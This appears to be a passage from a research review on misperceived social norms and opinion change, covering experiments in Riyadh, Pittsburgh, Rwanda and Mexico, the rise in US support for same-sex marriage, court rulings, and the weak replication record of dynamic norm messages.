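Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh in October 2017. By custom, Saudi husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives worked. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew half of the others. They answered anonymously on their own phones, and 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

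The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their own group. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The sign-up rate was 32 per cent among men who had seen the figure and 23 per cent among those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, among whom sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 per cent. The figure made no significant difference among men who had overestimated support.

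Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and reached about three quarters of them. Their answers show how far the effect had travelled:

| Husbands' reports after three to five months | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% (not significant) |
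| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |

Each man saw the figure privately, so it did not become common knowledge, but it still changed what many of them did. A husband can act on this information by himself, whereas someone deciding whether to march needs others to march at the same time.

In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. When the company told women before they chose that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home, 33 per cent picked the malls, compared with 18 per cent of women who weren't told.

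The 82 per cent came from a national survey of about 1,500 men. For half of them, the researchers used a technique that conceals each person's answer. It gave a similar figure of 80 per cent, so there is little sign that the men were lying. They seem to have misjudged one another mostly because they kept quiet. In a further survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Those men misjudged others badly, while men who discussed it often made only small errors.

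The finding has limits. Agreeing that women should be allowed to work is a weak commitment, and two thirds of the men who learned the true figure still took the gift card. The experiment also doesn't show that the change spread to families whose husbands never saw the figure.

### Anti-immigrant donations in Pittsburgh

People also hide opinions that many others would prefer they kept hidden. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, recruited 1,600 people around Pittsburgh in 2018. They truthfully told half of them that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city.

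The researchers then offered to donate money to a group that wants much less immigration, and to give each participant an extra dollar for authorising the donation. They quoted the founder's view that European-American culture needs a European-American majority. They promised half the participants anonymity, and used wording with the other half that suggested people in their area might see their names beside their decisions.

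| | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

Among people who heard that Clinton had won locally, about a third of those willing to donate in private were unwilling to do so when others might see. Hearing that Trump had won removed this reluctance without changing private donations. Hearing this also raised people's average estimate of how many local voters agreed with the founder, from 43 to 50 per cent. The researchers asked for that estimate after the donation, so some people may have inflated it to justify donating.

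The news also affected how people judged the donors. About 1,800 Democrats each decided how to split $2 with someone who had made the donation. They gave more to people who had donated publicly in an area that Trump had won than to any other donors. The researchers suggest that a public donation in such a place was weaker evidence of the donor's real views because it might reflect local pressure. The result fits the assumption in Granovetter's and Kuran's models that dissent becomes less risky as more people join in.

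This experiment compares news of a Trump win with news of a Clinton win, so it can't show on its own whether the first freed people to speak or the second silenced them. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in the weeks around the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's win freed them. Before the vote, people were less willing to donate when a surveyor would see their decision, and after Trump's victory that difference disappeared.

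Hidden support can come out suddenly even if only a minority holds it. Fewer than a third of these people would donate even in private. When it does come out, the majority may be surprised by how many of their neighbours disagree with them.

### Misjudged without being hidden

People can also underestimate how common a view is when nobody is hiding it. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Global Climate Change Survey asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 per cent said yes, but people guessed on average that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in every country. People who guessed higher were also more likely to be willing themselves, by 0.46 percentage points for each extra point in their guess, though this correlation doesn't show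 which came first.

Few people in these countries face punishment for wanting to slow global warming, so fear is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Some respondents may have overstated their own generosity and judged other people's more realistically. Evidence from an American sample partly eases this worry, because people who said they would give 1 per cent also donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity than other respondents.

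*Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) considers other causes of misjudged public opinion. Many climate policies have the support of at least two thirds of Americans, but 80 to 90 per cent of Americans underestimate it. Homophily, the tendency to mix with like-minded people, could lead opponents to underestimate support, but it could also lead supporters to overestimate it. The media may give a misleading picture. Guesses also tend to avoid extremes, so people overestimate the low support for political violence and underestimate the high support for some forms of gun control.

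That last tendency could account for part of the Saudi result, since a cautious guesser might say 63 per cent when the true figure is 87. But it can't by itself push a guess about a majority view below 50 per cent, so the 43 per cent in the climate survey must have another cause as well. So must the guesses Saudi men made months later, outside the hotel, when those who had never seen the figure thought only 44 per cent of their neighbours supported women working.

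Whether a cascade is likely depends partly on why people underestimate support for a view. Publishing the true level of support for climate action may make people more willing to do their share, but it is unlikely to bring out many secret supporters, because most supporters weren't hiding their views.

### Silence and habit

In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that nearly half of Americans censor their own opinions online. They also surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20. People were less likely to voice their opinions when they had larger audiences, posted less often and felt less support. Those who did speak often adjusted what they said to fit the group. A toned-down post may mislead readers more than silence does, because it adds to the apparent consensus.

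Even widespread silence hides a majority only if the larger side keeps quiet at a higher rate than the smaller one. Suppose 60 per cent of people hold one view and 40 per cent the other. If half of each side keeps quiet, the visible opinions still split 60 to 40. If half of the majority keeps quiet but only a tenth of the minority does, 30 people in every hundred speak for the larger side and 36 for the smaller one, which now looks like the majority. A cascade needs this kind of lopsided silence, and researchers can't detect it with a survey that only counts how many people censor themselves.

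In Kuran's model, people stop hiding their views once the pressure on them falls far enough. Zulfiqar (2026), in *Addicted to Conforming*, argues that hiding can become a habit. Each time people misrepresent their views, doing it again becomes mentally easier. They build up what Zulfiqar calls a "stock of falsification capital", so they may keep hiding their views after the pressure eases. If a shock pushes the stock below a critical level, the habit collapses abruptly. Zulfiqar applies the model to the revolutions of 1989 and to Egypt after the Arab Spring, where authoritarian values persisted.

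On this account, protecting dissenters or publishing an honest poll might do nothing for years, even where most people privately want change. The Riyadh experiment gives some reason to doubt that the habit is always strong, since men changed their decisions within minutes of seeing one number. But they only had to tick a box on a phone, which is much easier than telling friends the opposite of what one has said for a decade.

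### Why a correction releases opinion

Bursztyn and Yang (2021), in *Misperceptions about Others*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that people misjudged others in every area studied, and made much larger errors about people outside their own group. The studies came from 79 papers on economic, political and social questions, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Telling people the truth usually corrected their beliefs and sometimes changed their behaviour, but the change in behaviour often appeared only straight afterwards, so the lasting effects in Riyadh may be unusual.

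Large majorities that stay hidden out of fear of others' reactions are probably much rarer, though nobody has a reliable count. In the clearest cases, people could see others going along with a custom but seldom learned what they thought of it. One is Saudi views on working wives. The Riyadh paper mentions two others: in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation, and American students misjudged one another's attitudes to drinking. Hidden majorities are less likely on questions such as abortion in the United States, where both sides campaign loudly and people can easily find allies.

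A correction works by changing what people expect others to think of them, which matters most to those who already want to act. *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (Kamińska, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a model where each simulated person looks at a few neighbours. Someone hiding a view will voice it if just one of those neighbours voices it, but someone who sincerely holds the common view gives way only if all of them are against it. If a tenth of people dissent openly and everyone looks at four neighbours, a secret dissenter has a 34 per cent chance of seeing at least one ally, while a sincere conformist has a 0.01 per cent chance of facing four dissenters. These rules are assumptions, but the Pittsburgh results look much like them, since public donations rose until they matched private ones, which did not change.

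The Saudi evidence is less clear. Only 65 of the men had said that women should not be allowed to work outside the home. Among them, seeing the true figure raised sign-ups from about 11 to 22 per cent, but with so few men the difference was not statistically significant. If the effect was real, the figure may have persuaded some of them, or they may have begun to hide their objections because they now felt outnumbered. The researchers did not ask the men for their opinions again, so they couldn't tell which.

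Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin suggest that once people start to voice a view they had hidden out of shame, others who hear it more often may eventually adopt it too, through persuasion or conformity. Their experiment was too short to test this.

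## What drove the rise in support for same-sex marriage

Polls on same-sex marriage in the United States provide a long record of opinion, which the Pittsburgh experiment lacked. When Gallup first asked in 1996 whether the law should recognise such marriages, 27 per cent of adults said yes. Support reached 42 per cent in 2004, passed half for the first time in 2011 and stood at 71 per cent in both 2022 and 2023 (Gallup, 2023). It has slipped a little since.

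Most attitudes change more slowly than approval of same-sex marriage did. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, measured 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, had tracked for at least ten years. Half of them changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point a year. Approval of same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points a year between 1988 and 2016, and its total rise, from 12 to 59 per cent, was the largest of the 483.

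### The shape of the curve

Support in Gallup's polls rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, or about 1.7 points a year. The biggest one-year jump was from 44 to 53 per cent between May 2010 and May 2011, but half of that gain had disappeared by December. Support also fell from 46 to 40 per cent between 2007 and 2008, so single jumps are partly noise. Support rose by 15 points from 1996 to 2004, 2 from 2004 to 2010, 17 from 2010 to 2016 and 10 from 2016 to 2022. A few points of the early rise may come from a change in wording. In 2006 Gallup asked half its sample the old question, about "marriages between homosexuals", and the other half a new version. Support was 39 per cent on the old wording and 42 on the new.

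The rise in support doesn't look like a country passing a single tipping point. When Gallup first measured support, it was already above the 25 per cent that flipped the groups in Centola's naming game, but it took another 15 years to reach a majority. People who say yes to a pollster aren't a committed minority, and the tipping point in Centola's simulations was about 40 per cent when people had long memories. But support was already 42 per cent in 2004 and was back at 40 per cent in 2009, so if there was a national tipping point near that level, support stayed close to it for years without tipping.

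Support could have changed suddenly within local groups even though it rose smoothly nationally. If thousands of congregations, offices and families each switched within a few months, but at different times, the national average would still climb steadily, so national polls can't rule this out.

The sharpest turn came earlier, in answers to the General Social Survey's question about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "always wrong" fell from 77 per cent in 1991 to 66 per cent in 1993. Until about 1990, each generation had grown more hostile as it aged, but around 1992 the baby boomers, their elders and the youngest adults all became less hostile. Even so, Keleher and Smith found that 57 per cent still answered "always wrong" in 2004.

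Opposition to the Vietnam War grew more than twice as fast as support for same-sex marriage. In another long-running survey, the share of Americans who said the country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5 per cent in 1964 to 56.9 per cent in 1972, or about 4.3 points a year. Rosenfeld points out that the war itself changed in those years, as battlefield setbacks eroded people's belief that America could win it.

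### New generations or changed minds

A country's attitudes can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used 39,772 answers to the General Social Survey to separate this effect from that of people changing their minds. The share of people who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018.

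Their method estimates two slopes. The first is how much acceptance rises with each later birth year, among people surveyed in the same year. Multiplying it by the increase in respondents' average birth year over the period gives the part due to replacement. The second is how much acceptance rises with each later survey year, among people born in the same year. Multiplying it by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the part due to people changing their minds.

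| Period | Changed minds (points) | Replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Over the whole period, people changing their minds accounted for 58 per cent of the rise, and younger generations replacing older ones accounted for 37 per cent. The two figures don't add up to 100 because the method fits straight lines to a curve. In the first period, public opinion looked stable only because younger people's greater acceptance offset growing hostility among everyone else. After 2002, people changing their minds accounted for 79 per cent of the rise.

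Kranjac and Wagmiller used the question about relationships because the survey did not ask about marriage until 1988. For marriage itself, the sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach attributed only about a third of the change to younger generations replacing older ones. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which covers 13,483 adults between 1988 and 2018, also found that the rise came mainly from a shift across all ages. According to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, support rose between 2003 and 2013 from 17 to 31 per cent among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51 to 70 per cent among those born after 1980.

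The method can't separate the effects of growing older from those of living through particular events. It also compares different people each time, so a "changed mind" here means that people born in the same year gave different answers later. Still, generational replacement is too gradual to produce a sudden shift, so any cascade would have to be in the larger share of the rise, which came from changed minds.

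### Coming out

In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) tracked the views of the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016 to find out why people changed their minds. They compared each person's answers only with that person's earlier ones, which removes the influence of anything fixed, such as upbringing. People who had no gay friend or relative in one survey but had one in a later survey became over 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights. Support also rose among people who went to church less, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained more education.

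Contact with gay people made the largest difference overall of the causes that Lee and Mutz measured, but together these causes explained only about 4 points of the 13-point rise in support. One reason is that 64 per cent of the panel already had a gay friend or relative in 2008, and that share rose only to 71 per cent. Seven more people in a hundred, each 20 points more likely to approve, add about a point and a half to overall support.

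Most of the coming out had happened earlier. Rosenfeld used *Newsweek* polls to show that the share of Americans with a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 23 per cent in 1985 to 67 per cent in 2008. It passed half in about 1995, some 17 years before support for same-sex marriage did. Contact may therefore have changed opinion slowly, although the fact that one trend rose before the other is weak evidence of cause.

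Gay people were also more likely to come out to friends they expected to be sympathetic, which makes it harder to tell how much having a gay friend changed opinions. After Rosenfeld adjusted for age, party, region and other known predictors, having a gay friend was still associated with much more support. Someone who would otherwise have had a 35 per cent chance of supporting same-sex marriage had a 53 per cent chance if they had a gay friend. Lee and Mutz allowed for the possibility that changed opinions had led to the friendships, and still found that contact affected opinion.

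Threshold models fit coming out better than they fit the change in polled opinion. Each person who comes out may make it a little safer for the next, as each rioter does in Granovetter's model. The AIDS epidemic pushed gay men to organise politically, which meant being open about who they were, but it had no quick effect on general opinion. The share of Americans calling gay sex always wrong was 74 per cent in 1980 and 77 per cent in 1988. Millions of people had hidden their sexuality, but there is little sign of a hidden majority for same-sex marriage, which Kuran's model would need.

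When gay people came out, they also gave their friends and relatives firsthand evidence. This was nearly the reverse of an information cascade, since many people seem to have set aside the prevailing opinion after learning that someone they knew was gay.

### Television, leaders and the language of love

The evidence on television is thinner. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention gay characters on *Roseanne* and *Friends*, and the comedian Ellen DeGeneres coming out in 1997, among the changes that might have softened opinion, but they don't test any of them. DeGeneres came out several years after opinion turned, so this can't have started the change. But an influence like television, which could reach everybody at once, would help explain why Lee and Mutz also found that support rose about equally across ages, races, incomes and regions. It could also account for some of the rise that their measured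 causes left unexplained.

Rosenfeld thinks Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign may have helped start the shift. Clinton promised to end the ban on gay people serving in the military, and in his televised speech accepting the nomination he listed gay people among those whom politicians had treated as "them". But in office he signed two laws that set gay rights back, including one that blocked federal recognition of same-sex marriages. The evidence for his influence is mostly the timing, which Rosenfeld accepts is suggestive but not proof.

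Later cues from leaders had less detectable effect. Lee and Mutz tested whether Barack Obama's support had produced extra change among Democrats and African Americans, and whether Pope Francis's more sympathetic views had done so among Catholics. They found no extra change in either case. In 2004 the Democratic presidential nominee, John Kerry, refused to support same-sex marriage in Massachusetts, though more than half of Democrats already favoured legal recognition, according to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025). Support in the panel also rose faster among Republicans than among Democrats. Leaders probably influence opinion most when people have no experience of their own to go on, which was true of most Americans in 1992 but of far fewer by 2008.

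Campaigners also changed their argument. After the highest court in Massachusetts ordered the state to allow same-sex marriage in 2003, opponents spent several years trying to amend the state constitution to overturn the decision. Supporters introduced legislators to married couples from their own districts and talked about love and commitment. Rosenfeld credits this approach with defeating the amendment. Framing also mattered in experiments that Kranjac and Wagmiller cite, where people became more accepting of marriage rights when they read arguments that the issue was not inherently religious. In Massachusetts, the effects of framing and contact are hard to separate, because meeting the couples was part of how supporters made their argument.

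Support for same-sex marriage rose even though the main national groups supporting gay rights raised far less money than the main groups opposing them. Supporters raised less than a tenth as much as opponents in the early 1990s, and still barely a third as much in 2010. This fits the sceptics' view that expensive campaigns persuade few people.

### Court rulings and state laws

Massachusetts was the first of 35 states to allow same-sex marriage before the US Supreme Court extended it to the whole country in 2015. In a 2019 study, the psychologist Eugene Ofosu and colleagues used the different dates of legalisation to test whether the laws themselves changed attitudes. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, they took answers from about a million visitors to Project Implicit, a website that measures bias, and compared the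 trend in each state before and after legalisation. The site asks people their views directly and also times them as they sort words and pictures, on the theory that someone who associates gay people with bad things will sort faster when the two are grouped together.

Bias on both measures was already stable or falling before legalisation, and afterwards it fell about twice as fast. But in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias rose after the Supreme Court's ruling. Eric Hehman, the senior author, suggested that support there had not yet reached the level at which most people would accept the decision. Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia* reports that the team also found more warmth towards gay people after legalisation among more than 10,000 respondents to a national election survey, and calls the effect positive "if not huge".

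We can't tell from this design how much of the change the laws caused. States did not legalise at random, and attitudes in the first states to do so may have been about to change faster anyway. Hehman accepted that laws and attitudes might each affect the other. The website's visitors are also volunteers. Among the 1.4 million Americans who took its sexuality test between 2007 and 2024, the average age was 28, two thirds were women and only 19 per cent were conservative (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*). Lee and Mutz used a representative sample and found no extra change in states that had recently legalised, though their 1,378 participants may have been too few to detect a small effect.

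Legal victories don't always win people over at first. On a related question in Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Rights* series, the share giving the accepting answer fell from 60 per cent in early May 2003 to 48 per cent in late July. The Supreme Court struck down state laws against gay sex between the two polls. The share didn't get back to 59 per cent until 2007.

### Argued over or copied

Americans had many chances to hear the case against same-sex marriage. By 2008, supporters of same-sex marriage had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 2013 why they had changed their minds, about a third said they knew someone who was gay, and a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. Smaller shares mentioned how common it had become. People don't always notice when they are following others, so these answers probably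 understate the role of conformity.

Some of the rise may have come from people learning what to tell interviewers. But Charlesworth and colleagues report that anti-gay bias on Project Implicit's sorting task, which is harder to fake than a survey answer, fell by 64 per cent between 2007 and 2020. Private preferences therefore seem to have changed along with public ones, at least among the site's visitors.

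Much of this change probably came from people who had reasons they would still endorse on reflection. A man who came to support same-sex marriage because his brother came out is unlikely to want his old opinion back when reminded why he changed it. This is less clear for the part of the rise that Lee and Mutz could not explain, which may include people who changed their views simply because they sensed which way opinion was going.

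Of the three views, the sceptics' fits this history best, because contact and generational change drove much of the rise and took decades. The evidence for their emphasis on laws is weaker. The national curve gives little support to the case for AI-driven cascades. However, people who had grown more hostile for nearly two decades changed quickly, which shows that a long trend can reverse within a couple of years.

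The slowdown forecast concerns assistants that did not exist then, but the panel suggests how one might have slowed the change in people's views. Between 2008 and 2016, panel members became slightly more conservative and more Republican, while their support for same-sex marriage rose. An assistant that guessed its users' moral views from their politics would have expected that support to fall.

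## Campaigns, rulings and trend messages that changed perceived norms

Lee and Mutz found no extra rise in support for same-sex marriage in states that had recently legalised it. A law or ruling could still matter by changing the perceived norm, because everyone hears the same news about what the country now accepts. Researchers have tested whether court decisions, radio dramas and short messages about trends change perceived norms. In several of these studies, people changed their minds about what others accepted, and sometimes behaved differently, while their own beliefs hardly changed.

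### A ruling and the reaction to it

Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed the same 1,063 Americans five times between March and late July 2015, ending about four weeks after the Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country. People's own opinions stayed level, but their estimates of how many other Americans supported same-sex marriage jumped immediately after the ruling, among liberals and conservatives alike. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, members of the same research group wrote that the jump was twice the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. On Gallup's figures that would be more than 30 points within weeks, so they may have meant twice the average rise in a single year.

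Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment with more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read that the Court was likely to rule for same-sex marriage, and others that it was likely to rule against it. The researchers had made up the "expert panel" that gave the forecast, as Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* explains. People who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support for same-sex marriage and were more accepting of it themselves.

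Personal attitudes differed between groups in the experiment but did not change in the panel, possibly because the experiment compared two opposite forecasts. Part of the gap may come from people who became less accepting when they expected the Court to refuse.

The panel can't show what people were responding to in the summer of 2015. They may have trusted the Court's sense of public opinion, but they also saw Pride parades, wedding photographs all over social media and a White House lit in rainbow colours.

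In 2022 the Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, let researchers separate the two explanations because it went against majority opinion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the ruling. If people had taken their idea of the norm from the Court, their estimates of public support for legal abortion should have fallen. Instead, between the leak and the ruling, those estimates rose by 2.4 points in a panel surveyed repeatedly and by 2.0 points in a separate set of samples. Clark and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy coverage of the opposition, including widely shared polls in which most Americans wanted abortion to stay legal.

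Personal opinions again changed little. Moral objections to abortion did not change, and support for legal access rose only in the separate samples, by 2.6 points. People did follow the Court on narrower questions. After the leak, Republicans became more likely to say that the Court should overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had established the right to abortion. After the ruling, which concerned a 15-week limit, the average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb fell from above 15 weeks to below 15, although doctors usually put that point at about 23 or 24 weeks.

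On this evidence, people read the norm mainly from the public's reaction, which is much easier to imitate than a court ruling.

People's stated opinions have sometimes moved towards a court's ruling. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert used a telephone survey of the same Iowans before and after their state's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. The decision was very unpopular at the time, but some respondents changed their answers. The researchers attributed this to pressure from the new norm that the court had signalled. People under such pressure may change what they tell an interviewer before they change what they think.

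### A year of radio drama in Rwanda

Unlike these surveys, *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) measured whether people behaved differently afterwards. It studied Rwanda, where radio had helped to incite the 1994 genocide, in which killers murdered about three quarters of the Tutsi minority in three months. Ten years later the organisation LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *New Dawn*, to promote reconciliation. Its two fictional communities stood for Hutu and Tutsi, since censors would not have allowed the writers to name either group. In the story, a boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love, defy their leaders and start a youth coalition for peace.

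Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly chose one community in each pair to hear *New Dawn*. The other community heard a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. She recruited 40 adults in each community, 480 in all. Once a month for a year, research assistants played that month's four 20-minute episodes on a stereo to each assembled group. At the end, participants showed how strongly they agreed with a series of statements by pointing to one of four circles of increasing size.

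The scriptwriters wanted to teach listeners that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it and that traumatised people can recover. *New Dawn*'s listeners were no more likely than the others to believe any of this, and were somewhat less likely to believe in recovery. Many rejected the lesson about gradual violence because of their own experience, and one recalled that the killing had come "like a sudden rain".

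Their ideas of proper conduct did change. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, a year of *New Dawn* lowered that chance to about 40 per cent. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree. Paluck notes that some endorsed mixed marriage while still believing that it often causes tension.

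To test behaviour, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes at a farewell party and left the group to decide who would look after them. In the communities that had heard the health drama, somebody usually proposed giving the stereo to the local authority and everyone else agreed. Observers recorded one dissenting opinion across the six health drama communities and seven across the six *New Dawn* communities. They also recorded seven remarks about the group's ability to cooperate in the *New Dawn* communities, compared with one in the health drama communities.

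*New Dawn* also seems to have reduced preference falsification. In private interviews, its listeners and those of the health drama agreed to the same degree that there was mistrust in their community. When researchers asked about trust again in front of neighbours, 39 per cent of comments from health drama listeners flatly denied any mistrust, compared with 7 per cent from *New Dawn* listeners.

Paluck interprets the results as a change in perceived norms, but her questions only partly support this. Most of the statements she classed as norms concerned what people ought to do, or what advice respondents would give their own children. Only the statement about mistrust was directly about the people around respondents, and the two groups did not differ on it. So *New Dawn* probably changed what listeners thought it proper to do and say, but it is less clear that it changed how they saw their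 neighbours. Paluck also could not tell whether the new norms led to the new behaviour or the other way round.

### Hearing the same programme alone

Rwandans in the experiment listened in groups, and Paluck suspected this mattered because each person heard the story and also saw the others hearing it. Arias (2018), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, separated these two effects in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village in southern Mexico, in 2013. With UNESCO and a local organisation, he produced a 57-minute audio drama about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. Its lines presented condemnation of wife-beating as the village's view, not just the characters'.

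The village had a loudspeaker, but steep slopes kept its sound from reaching some houses. Within its reach, Arias invited randomly chosen households to hear the broadcast together beside the town hall, and the rest could listen from home. Beyond its reach, he gave some households the drama on a CD and took care not to reveal that others had it too. The remaining households there received nothing and served as the baseline. Over the next few days, interviewers questioned about 340 people in 200 households.

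| How the household could hear the drama | Perceived rejection of violence by the community | Would intervene or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | Signed a petition for a support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to a public meeting | +0.63 | +14 points | +16 points |
| Loudspeaker only | +0.43 | +10 points (borderline) | +1 point (not significant) |
| CD at home | −0.14 (not significant) | −4 points (not significant) | −3 points (not significant) |

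The first column of results is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. All figures are differences from the baseline households.

Claims about what their neighbours believed changed people's view of the village's beliefs when they could assume that the whole village was listening, but had no detectable effect on people who listened alone. People invited to the meeting were also more willing to act, although only about one in four invited households attended. Knowing about the meeting may have been enough for the rest.

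The households with CDs lived in a different part of the village from those in reach of the loudspeaker, so the comparison depends on the two areas being alike, and Arias found that they were similar on a range of household characteristics. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of the CD.

Inviting people to the public meeting also made them more pessimistic than the CD listeners about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that they may have learned from the broadcast how common the violence was, as well as how many people condemned it, or that they may have feared a backlash from some of the men.

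In Riyadh, by contrast, husbands acted on a figure they saw privately. That figure came from the men sitting in the same room, whereas the Mexican villagers had only a drama as evidence of what their neighbours thought. *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025) explains why private information may fail when people depend on one another's reactions. A woman who learns that most people support women's activism may still hold back if she thinks everyone else is still mistaken about that support.

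The economists Jensen and Oster found in 2009 that after cable television reached new viewers in India, fewer of them said violence against women was acceptable. The programmes showed other ways of life and may have persuaded viewers directly. But viewers also knew that their neighbours were watching, so the result fits a change in the perceived norm equally well.

### Messages that a norm is changing

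A court ruling can't be obtained on demand, and a year of radio drama takes a lot of work, but a dynamic norm message, which tells people that a norm is changing, can be a single sentence. Such messages also suit causes that most people have not joined. Hearing that few people are vegetarian may put diners off, but hearing that the number is growing might not.

Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, tested trend messages in three online and two field experiments. In the best-known experiment, customers at a campus café read a short statement before ordering lunch. One version said that three in ten Americans had started trying to eat less meat in recent years, and the other said that three in ten try to eat less meat. Stanford News (2017) reported that 34 per cent of customers who read the first version ordered a meal without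 meat, compared with 17 per cent of those who read the second.

Sparkman and Walton propose two mechanisms. In the first, which they call preconformity, people expect the new behaviour to become normal and adopt it early. In the second, learning that others have changed leads people to reconsider whether change is possible, important or right for someone like them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Changing Norms Can Spur Eco-Friendly Behavior* illustrates the second mechanism with smoking. Hearing that most people don't smoke does little to help a smoker quit, but hearing how many smokers have begun to quit shows them that people like them can.

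Preconformity would change the outcome in Granovetter's model. Suppose 30 per cent of people have dropped a custom and the tipping point is 40 per cent, so the share would normally fall back. A message then convinces everyone that 45 per cent will soon have dropped it. If people act on that forecast, everyone with a threshold of 45 per cent or lower drops the custom. Because 45 per cent is above the tipping point, these people make up more than 45 per cent of the population, and the forecast comes true. A message giving only the current share would not have set off this change.

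### The replication record

Other researchers have struggled to repeat the café result. In *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2024) told 1,294 British adults either that a growing number of people were eating less meat or that an unchanging minority were. The trend message had no greater effect on people's attitudes, interest or intentions, either immediately or a week later. Adding a graph of the trend helped at first but did not improve the changes over the following week. An earlier study by the same group had also found no advantage for trend messages.

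Çoker, Pechey and colleagues (2022), in *A dynamic social norm messaging intervention to reduce meat consumption*, randomised when 22 restaurants inside British shops would display a dynamic norm message, and found no effect on what customers bought. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, on the blog Regression to the Meat, collects this and other trials up to April 2026. Its author, who has published a meta-analysis of attempts to reduce meat eating, concludes that most of these trials detect no effect and that the rest usually find an effect of one or two percentage points.

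| Setting | Compared with | Change in the share of meatless sales |
|---|---|---|
| Campus café, 2017 | Message about current behaviour | +17 points |
| Three trials on restaurant and web menus, 2020 | No message | +1 to +2.5 points, not always significant |
| Fine-dining Italian restaurant, 2020 | No message | −3.7 points |
| 22 in-store restaurants, 2022 | No message | None detected (margin of about 1.6 points either way) |
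| Workplace cafeterias, 2025 | No message | −2.2 points (not significant) |
| German burger chain, 2026 | Other branches | About +1 point |

The burger chain also showed customers pictures of plant-based dishes, and the company, not the researchers, chose which branches took part, so the messages may not have caused even that small rise.

Weikertová and colleagues, one of several teams to pool results, combined their own online experiments in 2024. Regression to the Meat reports an effect of 0.07 standard deviations on people's preference for vegetarian meals. That would move a typical person from the middle to about 53rd place in a line of 100 people ordered by that preference. The messages did change how people saw the trend, but their preference barely changed.

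*Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026), the largest analysis, combined 79 studies from 49 articles on environmental behaviour in general. It found correlations of between 0.03 and 0.10 between receiving a dynamic norm message and behaving accordingly, so the message accounts for at most about 1 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Messages had larger effects when they described change over a short period, and when they said both that more people were doing the behaviour and that people approved of it.

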